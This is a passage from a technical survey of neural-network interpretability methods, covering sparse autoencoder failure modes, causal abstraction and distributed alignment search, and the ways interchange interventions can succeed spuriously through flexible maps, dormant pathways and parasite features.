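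Absorption is worse, because it leaves a gap in a latent that looks complete. In the same model, latent 6510 of one SAE is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 is active on that word in its various spellings. Its dictionary vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a probe uses for "starts with S", about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 would normally be, so it adds a similar amount of first-letter information.

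To check that the model uses this information, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and ablated one latent at a time. Ablating latent 1085 hurt the model's answer far more than ablating any other. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's vector before ablating it, the ablation no longer hurt the answer. The model was getting the first letter from a latent that anyone reading its top examples would have labelled "short".

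The same arithmetic that favours objects over properties causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles. With a separate latent for each, the sparsity penalty applies to a total activation of 2 whenever the word is "short". A merged latent that points along their sum reduces the total to 1.41, provided that the general "starts with S" latent switches off. The merged latent can replace both because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". The general latent still handles all the other words that start with S.

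Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a four-latent SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became a combination of both features' directions.

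Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved information about the first letter to another position in the text.

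Splitting cannot always fix a latent that covers too many inputs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. A latent with a plain ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from all other inputs. Requiring several latents to be active at once can select a smaller region, but that region cannot have a hole in it. If the examples of a general concept surround those of a specific one, no such combination can pick out the general concept without including the specific one.

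Zhang and colleagues also point out that finding which latents represent a given concept is a different problem from working out what a given latent represents. A search for latents that activate on tigers could return one that also activates on cars, and "tiger" would then be too narrow a label for it.

### Labels that miss cases

Absorption is one reason a latent may fail to respond to inputs that fit its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such failures whatever their cause. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated it and asked for ten more of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. The method uses no written label, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

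They applied this to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the generated texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges compared generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that did activate it. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts, so flaws in the generated texts rarely explained the failures.

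Most interpretable latents did well on this test, but average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The same decline appeared in seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. In the largest SAEs, Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of latents from these averages because they were too rarely active or did not respond reliably to short extracts.

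### SAEs without a trained network

A latent can also have an accurate label without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether marked words in new texts activated the latent.

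In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Scores were near chance only for a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the network could not recognise the word.

SAE latents from a random network can score as interpretable because the network's input already has structure. Each word has the same vector whenever it appears, and multiplying these vectors by random weights still leaves a distinct pattern for each word. In one untrained model, a latent responded to the word "trainers". Heap and colleagues found that latents in random networks tended to respond to just one or a few tokens at every depth, while the later layers of trained networks had latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens and still had accurate explanations. SAEs can therefore find things in trained networks that are absent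 from random ones, but an average interpretability score doesn't show this difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. They tested three versions, which fixed the dictionary vectors at random values, fixed the encoder's weights at random values, or trained the dictionary vectors but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and scored 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a benchmark of causal editing.

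The third version is less random than it sounds, because a vector that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. Still, the result shows that an SAE can do well on an interpretability test or a causal benchmark without finding the network's own directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions are known. They generated 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. However, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth, TopK,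 recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

### The effects of a single latent

A label describes when a latent is active, but it often suggests an effect too. For example, switching off a latent labelled "France" should make the model less likely to mention France. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether latents have consistent effects of this kind in three types of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. They took up to 64 contexts in which a latent was active, removed it from the reconstruction in each, and recorded how every output score changed. They then checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction across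 contexts. They measured each change against the output from the full reconstruction, not the original activation, so that the SAE's errors would cancel out.

One group of latents came from a search for those involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Depending on the type of SAE, 14% to 36% showed some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

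Another group contained 239 latents that were active on at least 90% of examples in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Three of them had a single consistent direction.

These latents still affected the model's performance. In one task, the prompt defined labels for sets of trigger words, and the model had to give the right label for a new list. Removing nine latents of a TopK SAE together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar levels of activity left it at 94% on average.

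Hoang and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the latents do. If a latent helps the model copy a word, removing it will lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The results are therefore strong evidence against treating a latent as a fixed steering direction, but weaker evidence against treating it as a variable. In the sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained, the effect of the neuron that marks where a quotation opens also depends on which kind of quotation mark is there. A latent with varying effects can still have a definite role, but researchers then have to state in advance how the effect should vary. Hoang and colleagues studied only one layer of one model, and many of the latents fitted none of their categories.

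### Training on effects and computations

The ordinary SAE objective doesn't depend on what the network does with its activations, so several variants change the objective. In 2024 Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs, which make functional substitution part of training by penalising changes in the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the activations. If the egg-and-cube layer had the extra neuron h₃ for size, with an outgoing weight of zero, an ordinary SAE would have to represent size to keep its reconstruction error low, but an end-to-end SAE could leave size out because the output doesn't depend on it.

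It would not remove the preference for objects, however. The property and object dictionaries both reproduce the output exactly, so the choice again depends on the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the object dictionary (1.41) than for the property dictionary (2).

Other variants describe a step of computation instead of a single state. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output through a sparse set of latents. Jacobian SAEs, which Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2025, use latents for both a layer's input and its output, and add a penalty that makes each output latent depend on few input latents. Both methods make it easier to trace how one latent affects another, which helps researchers assemble latents into circuits.

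*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE on neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activations. In the simplest version, a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the output score changes with it, so an active neuron that doesn't affect the score contributes nothing. The SAE finds groups of neurons that tend to contribute together.

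The researchers tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using the network's highest class score for each picture. In the middle layers, the groups matched image classes more closely than groups from an SAE trained on activations. They were also more useful for intervening on the network. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of a layer's channels (filters that each scan the whole picture) greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected others. When the researchers kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise that class and little else. Across the 1,000 classes, disabling a class took fewer channels when the channels were chosen by contribution rather than by activation.

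This fixes the test of use, but contributions leave out information that activations contain. For a red cube in the egg-and-cube layer, the winning score is h₁ + h₂, and each neuron contributes 1. For a blue egg, the winning score is −h₁ − h₂, and both neurons are −1, so each still contributes 1. The contributions are also 1 for the other two objects. An SAE trained on these contributions would find a single pattern, in which both neurons support the answer, and could not learn colour or shape.

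## Alignments with a hypothesised algorithm

With an SAE, researchers find candidate variables first and interpret them later, while with a probe they start from a single concept. They can also start from a whole algorithm. They write down a procedure with named variables that would solve the network's task, then check whether some part of the network plays the role of each variable.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides this work into three stages: state the algorithm, search for an alignment between its variables and parts of the network, and test the alignment with interchange interventions. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by computing x + y first and then adding z. Suppose one group of neurons holds x + y. The network outputs 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). If we rerun the network on that input but give those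 neurons the activations they have on (4, 5, 6), they should hold 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12, which neither input gives by itself. If the swap works for every pair of inputs, the neurons hold x + y and later layers use them as x + y.

### Intervening and translating

Both the algorithm and the network are causal models. To say that one is a simplified version of the other, we need a definition that covers interventions as well as ordinary outputs. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, proposed one based on a function τ, which translates each state of the detailed model into values for the simple model's variables. Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. If L(x, i) is the state that the network reaches on input x under an intervention i, the main condition is

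τ(L(x, i)) = H(τ(x), ω(i))

Here τ(x) is the translated input and ω(i) is the intervention corresponding to i on the algorithm. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result (left side) gives the same result as translating the input and then intervening on the algorithm (right side), for every input and every intervention in a chosen set.

In the egg-and-cube layer, suppose the input is a red cube and i sets h₂ to −1. The network reaches (1, −1) and outputs "red egg", which translates to "colour is red, shape is egg". The algorithm reaches the same state when it starts with a red cube and sets the shape to "egg".

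The definition would be too weak if we could choose ω freely, as the 2017 paper *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* allowed. Beckers and Halpern give an example with two variables, X₁ and X₂. In the first model X₂ copies X₁, and in the second the two are unrelated. If ω turns "set X₁ to 1" into "set both to 1", the second model counts as a faithful description of the first. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. One intervention corresponds to another only if τ maps the states allowed by the first exactly onto the states allowed by the second. Setting X₁ alone doesn't correspond to setting both, because it leaves X₂ open.

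They expect a stricter version, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. Each variable of the algorithm has its own group of low-level variables, and τ computes its value from that group alone. The groups don't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none. The definition excludes sums like total cholesterol when the same total can have different effects depending on its makeup.

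### Hierarchical equality

The standard example is a task from psychological research on reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the answer is

y = (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

This is true when both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, and then compares them.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network that implements this algorithm. A simplified version uses one number per object, say a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4. Its first layer has four neurons:

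ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The first two add up to D, the difference within the left pair, and the last two add up to E, the difference within the right pair. Later layers compute |D − E| − 0.9(D + E) and output "false" if the result is positive, which happens only when exactly one pair matches.

To test the alignment, we run the network on a base input and replace its first two neurons with their values on a source input:

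| Input | Left equal? | Right equal? | First layer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (a, a, b, b) | Yes | Yes | (0, 0, 0, 0) | True |
| Source (a, b, c, c) | No | Yes | (0, 1, 0, 0) | False |
| Base with the source's left equality | No | Yes | (0, 1, 0, 0) | False |

The algorithm also gives "false" when we replace its left equality with the source's, so the network passes this test. But copying the whole layer from this source would also have given "false". The source (a, b, c, a) is more informative because neither of its pairs matches, so its answer is "true", like the base's. Copying only its left equality should still give "false", and the network does output "false".

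The translation also merges values. The left pair can differ by 1, 2 or 3, and all three differences count as "not equal". Merging them is acceptable only because later layers produce the same answer for all three, and this requirement makes proportionality part of the definition.

With three possible objects there are 81 inputs. These give 6,561 swaps for each equality and 531,441 swaps that take the two equalities from different sources. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that their hand-written network agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

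### Scoring an alignment

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps tested)

If the base and the source are always the same input, this is just the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

An IIA has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose the two objects in each pair match half the time, independently of the other pair. If swapping the left equality changes nothing in the network, the swap still scores 50%, because half of the sources have the same left equality as the base. Copying the whole layer from the source also scores 50%. But if only a tenth of the sources had a different left equality from the base, a swap that changed nothing would score 90%.

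An average can also hide a small group of inputs on which the algorithm always fails. The measure in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) avoids this by taking the largest discrepancy over all interventions, though a single bad case can then determine the result.

### Distributed alignment search

Early studies tested possible locations one at a time. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) considered 36 locations in BERT, an early transformer, and studied the most promising one. BERT behaved like the proposed algorithm there only on certain subsets of the examples, the largest containing 98. The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues used a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT model got 88% right and partly matched the structure of the algorithm that had generated the answers. An LSTM, an older type of network,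 got 46% right and showed no such structure.

This approach has two problems. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, which is far too many to test one by one. And if the network stores its variables along directions that don't line up with neurons, it's possible that none of those choices will work.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) solved both problems with distributed alignment search (DAS). They illustrate it with a network that computes "p and q". The network codes each input as 0 or 1, rotates the pair by 20° and holds the result in two neurons. It answers "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. The input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the input (0, 1) gives (−0.34, 0.94), which adds up to 0.60.

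Suppose the base is (0, 1), and we want to take p from the source (1, 1). Both p and q are then true, so the answer should change to "true". If we swap the first neuron, we get (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the network still answers "false". If we instead undo the rotation first, we recover (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and reapplying the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), so the network answers "true".

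In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, the variable to look for, a layer, and a number of coordinates k for the variable to occupy.
2. A program draws many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, it runs the algorithm on the base with the variable's value taken from the source. The algorithm's answer becomes the target.
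3. The program runs the network on both inputs and multiplies each activation vector by a matrix R. It replaces the first k coordinates of the base's vector with the source's, multiplies the result by R⁻¹, and lets the rest of the network run.
4. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to the target. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After training, the researcher measures the IIA on new pairs.

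When there are two variables, each has its own k coordinates, and their values can come from different sources. The alignment map R is an orthogonal matrix, so it rotates or reflects the activation vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The training label for R is only the final answer that the network should give, not the variable's value.

A full rotation takes many parameters in a large model. Rotating a whole BERT layer, with the vectors for all positions in the text joined together, would take about 15.4 billion. Learning only the subspace that the swap uses takes far fewer, about 512 × 2 for two directions among 512 neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with billions of parameters, and found that Alpaca solved a simple numerical problem with an algorithm that people can follow. The alignment still held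 after several changes to the inputs and instructions.

Researchers still use DAS. Feucht and colleagues used it to find the subspaces that carry the sum when Llama computes "six months after August". However, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard version requires a manual search over the subspace size k.

### The original results

The first network that Geiger and colleagues studied with DAS had three layers and solved hierarchical equality perfectly on new inputs. Each object was a random list of numbers. They compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task: one computes both equalities, one computes only the left equality before the final step, and one only copies the first object. With 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates per variable, the IIAs were:

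| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

For both equalities in layer 1, the best alignment from a limited search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of variables to single neurons gave 0.73. The network therefore seems to compute both equalities in its first layer, but not in separate neurons.

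These figures are the best of three runs, scored on the same pairs used to train the rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and scored it on held-out pairs. With linear maps, they found a similar pattern, including the sharp fall by the third layer.

The IIA of 0.90 for left equality is odd, because an alignment that works perfectly for both equalities should already contain one that works for the left equality alone. The search probably missed a better alignment. The original paper acknowledges that the result depends on the starting point of R, so a low IIA is weak evidence that a variable is absent.

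Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform the task at chance. IIA stayed at chance in small networks too, but it rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer contains more structure that the search can exploit.

The second experiment used a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differed in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed algorithm's two variables are whether the first of the differing words implies the second and whether the sentences contain a negation. In layer 9, with 256 coordinates for each variable, the IIA was 1.00. Assigning the variables to single neurons gave an IIA of 0.51.

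A perfect score did not establish what the subspace contained. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace for "the first word implies the second", to see whether it split into smaller variables. They found that part of the subspace carried the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, and concluded that it stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The first test could not distinguish these cases, because copying both words also copies the relation. The same check on the left equality in the first experiment scored about 0.50, which suggests that the network had computed the equality and was not just storing the two objects.

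### What the method tests and what it assumes

A probe tests whether a quantity has the correct value for each input, and steering tests whether changing it has the correct effect. An interchange intervention can succeed reliably only if both are true, whereas SAE training tests neither. If the swapped coordinates held the right-hand equality instead of the left-hand one, they would bring the wrong value from the source. If later layers did not use them, the swap would never change the answer. Taking the values of two variables from different sources also tests whether they can be set separately, and held-out pairs test the alignment on new interventions, though only of the same kind as those used in training.

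However, DAS requires a guess about the algorithm. It can rank only the algorithms that someone has proposed, and several may fit the same network. A researcher who had never considered equality would have learned from the first experiment only that the network doesn't seem to represent the first object as a separate variable.

It also requires researchers to be able to generate bases and sources that differ in the variable, and the result covers only the range of inputs they use. For example, if they used only red cubes and blue eggs, and each swap replaced both neurons, the mistaken description of the egg-and-cube layer as holding only colour would score 100%.

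Finally, DAS assumes that the alignment map is orthogonal. This suits variables whose directions are at right angles, as in the original egg-and-cube layer. In the re-mixed version, (c + z, z), the directions for colour c and shape z are at 45°, so no swap along a single direction can replace the colour exactly without changing the shape.

Even so, swapping along the direction (0.8, −0.6) gives the right name for all 16 combinations of base and source. When the base is a blue cube, (0, 1), and the source is a red cube, (2, 1), the swap produces (1.28, 0.04). The last layer reads shape from the second neuron, whose value has dropped from 1 to 0.04 although both objects are cubes. The answer is still "red cube", which is correct, and the IIA is still 100% because it counts only the winning answer.

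A more general linear map recovers colour and shape exactly by using h₁ − h₂ as one coordinate and h₂ as the other. The map must still be restricted in some way, because Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, arbitrary invertible maps can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task.

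## When an alignment succeeds for the wrong reason

A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that researchers can control a network as if it ran the proposed algorithm, but the network may still do something quite different when nobody intervenes. The score can mislead if the alignment map does the computing itself, or if swapping activations changes the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use for that variable.

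### Unrestricted maps

Sutter and colleagues derive their result about arbitrary invertible maps from five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts qualify because each is a finite string of tokens, and so do digital images.
2. No two inputs give the same activation vector at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that makes it the clear winner, without a tie.
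4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task then aligns perfectly with the network, meaning that some invertible map makes every interchange intervention produce the algorithm's answer.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail when a model's last layer is too narrow for every token to be a possible top prediction, but this seems rare.

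The proof amounts to building a lookup table. Suppose the activation vectors for the twenty pictures of eggs and cubes differ slightly, so that one red cube gives (1.01, 0.98) and another gives (0.97, 1.02). An absurd algorithm could have a single variable, "the object is in the left half of the picture". It computes this variable, then checks it against the picture, and outputs the right name if they agree or "blue egg" if they don't. Without interventions they always agree, so the algorithm solves the task.

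To align the layer with this algorithm, we number the pictures and let the map turn each picture's activation vector into its number written twice, so picture 3 becomes (3, 3) and picture 7 becomes (7, 7). We treat the first coordinate as the variable. Replacing picture 3's first coordinate with picture 7's gives (7, 3). No picture has this code, so we can choose which activation vector the inverse map returns for it. The code identifies both pictures, so we can work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap. If picture 3 shows a red cube on the left and picture 7 shows something on the right, the output is "blue egg". The inverse map can then return (−1.2, −0.9), which the last layer classifies as "blue egg".

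There are 380 mixed codes like this and infinitely many activation vectors for each name, so every code can have its own vector. This keeps the map invertible, and all 400 possible swaps give the algorithm's answer. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It requires countable inputs so that they use only countably many activation vectors and leave enough for the mixed codes.

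In this example, the person who builds the map, not the layer, works out which half of the picture the object is in and stores the results in the map.

### Flexible maps in practice

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, the most flexible of which were reversible neural networks.

In the hierarchical equality task, the two equalities had seemed easy to find in the first layer and largely gone by the third when linear maps were used. With flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. Flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Even with flexible maps, IIA stayed near 50% for the algorithm that copies the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this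 to the limited capacity of their maps, because the layers do seem to contain that object's identity.

The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a task about names. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person's name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because a randomly initialised model violates the fifth assumption.

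The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training started. Smaller nonlinear maps reached a perfect score only as training went on, and the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map, unlike the flexible one, was measuring something real, but they say they can't justify this formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

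Their main caveat is that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. It guarantees only that a map fitting every case exists, which they describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The learned map scored poorly on the test when the training and test sentences used different names. It did generalise to new sentences when the names were shared, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

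The map therefore needs some restriction, but every restriction assumes something about how the network stores its variables. Linear maps, for example, would miss the token position that some GRUs store in onion-like layers. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. It resembles the older question of how powerful a probe should be, which researchers never fully settled.

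### Dormant pathways

Restricting the map to rotations rules out the lookup table, but a swap can still succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x. Its hidden neurons h₁, h₂ and h₃ have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. h₁ is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output. h₂ is dormant, because it would affect the output if it were nonzero but is always 0. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

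Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Swapping along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁, and the swap spreads this difference over both neurons, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces the correct output by using a difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which is normally inactive.

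Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, even though replacing only part of the pair changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and then mention one of them again. One has Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". Wang and colleagues had already studied how the model finds the answer, "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between them but had shown no significant contribution. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the position signal there and in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over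 the wrong one, where more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average:

| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| One learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

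Replacing the entire feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but replacing one direction within it cut that preference by almost half. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers. In the residual stream, by contrast, replacing everything and replacing one direction had similar effects.

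Feed-forward layers have many disconnected dimensions that can contribute to this problem. Each one in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 coordinates of the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions don't affect its output. Small changes to a layer's weights can also replace a fact in a language model even if the layer doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues suggest that dormant pathways explain this, perhaps because the edit opens a new pathway.

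### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that the direction of a real variable need not be orthogonal to them. A test that penalises a direction for having a component that later layers ignore could then reject a correct answer.

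They apply the test to h₃ in the copying network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first vector has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Using only the second, they calculate that the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify h₃ as an illusion, even though it is the neuron that carries the number.

This calculation uses the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale such a vector to length 1 in order to swap along the whole line it spans, and the output is then 5. So their test does not reject h₃. It doesn't reject the misleading diagonal either, because removing the diagonal's disconnected part leaves a vector along the same line, (0, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. The copying network is too small to show whether the test works, because only one direction in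 it affects the output.

Wu and colleagues also think two descriptions of the copying network are both right. A program that computes x − x + x copies its input in two ways, and one can regard either copy as the real one. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, where rotating the hidden layer would make the diagonal take the role of h₃. They reply that in a real transformer, the same rotation would have to mix the neurons of a feed-forward layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

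The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. Wu and colleagues argue that no variable was found, because the swap changes only 4.2% of answers in a model with 91.6% accuracy. They point out that the preference measure can fall by half without any change in behaviour, such as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues consider a 50% reduction important because several components often contribute to one answer, and three components with this effect would together reverse it.

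The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of about 4% in the feed-forward layer and 70% in the residual stream, so both groups locate the signal in the same place. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of the original paper. A strict IIA threshold would have excluded the feed-forward direction here, but it wouldn't always help, since the diagonal in the copying network scores 100%.

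Makelov and colleagues had reported a similar effect for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Here the reply by Wu and colleagues seems clearly right. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it matched nothing more specific than "return the source's answer". Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

### Parasite features

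A dormant pathway uses a direction that is normally inactive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a swap can also exploit directions the network regularly uses for other purposes.

A hypothetical language model chooses "are" when a coordinate n is above 0 and "is" otherwise. Every subject in the experiment is singular, with n = −0.5. We add a neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but it has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect anything. Under an absurd rule, masculine subjects would take "is" and feminine subjects would take "are".

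The base is "The man next to the counter", with (g, n) = (−1, −0.5), and the source is "The woman next to the counter", with (1, −0.5). The two differ by (2, 0). A swap along the direction at 45° between g and n transfers only the part of this difference along that direction, (1, 1), so the base becomes (0, 0.5). Since n is now above 0, the model writes "are", as the rule predicts. Swapping from the man sentence into the woman sentence gives (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is", again as the rule predicts.

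Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a combination of a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into groups, and a steering direction, which changes the output, when the network doesn't connect the two. In a real model, the steering direction might be a gender direction that helps to choose between "he" and "she", and the discriminative direction might be a number direction that is active whenever a subject is plural. Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions that Makelov and colleagues described as a special case of parasite features.

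A rotation can create a parasite only if the groups are far enough apart. If g were ±0.3 instead of ±1, the two subjects would differ by only 0.6, and no rotation could raise n by more than 0.3, so the verb would stay singular. A general linear map doesn't have this limit because it can read along one direction and write along another. Suppose it reads the difference of 0.6 along (1, 0) and writes it along (1, 2). The man's vector then changes from (−0.3, −0.5) to (0.3, 0.7), and the verb becomes plural.

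Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever three conditions hold. One direction must separate the two groups, another must steer the output, and each group must be compact enough that swaps within it don't flip the output. They prove a similar theorem for rotations, with a stricter condition on the separation between the groups.

They then looked for parasites in trained models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation vector, linearly mixes two of the resulting coordinates, and swaps one of them. In Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number in held-out sentences. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations had about as much effect as the more flexible maps, possibly because the rotations had found parasites too.

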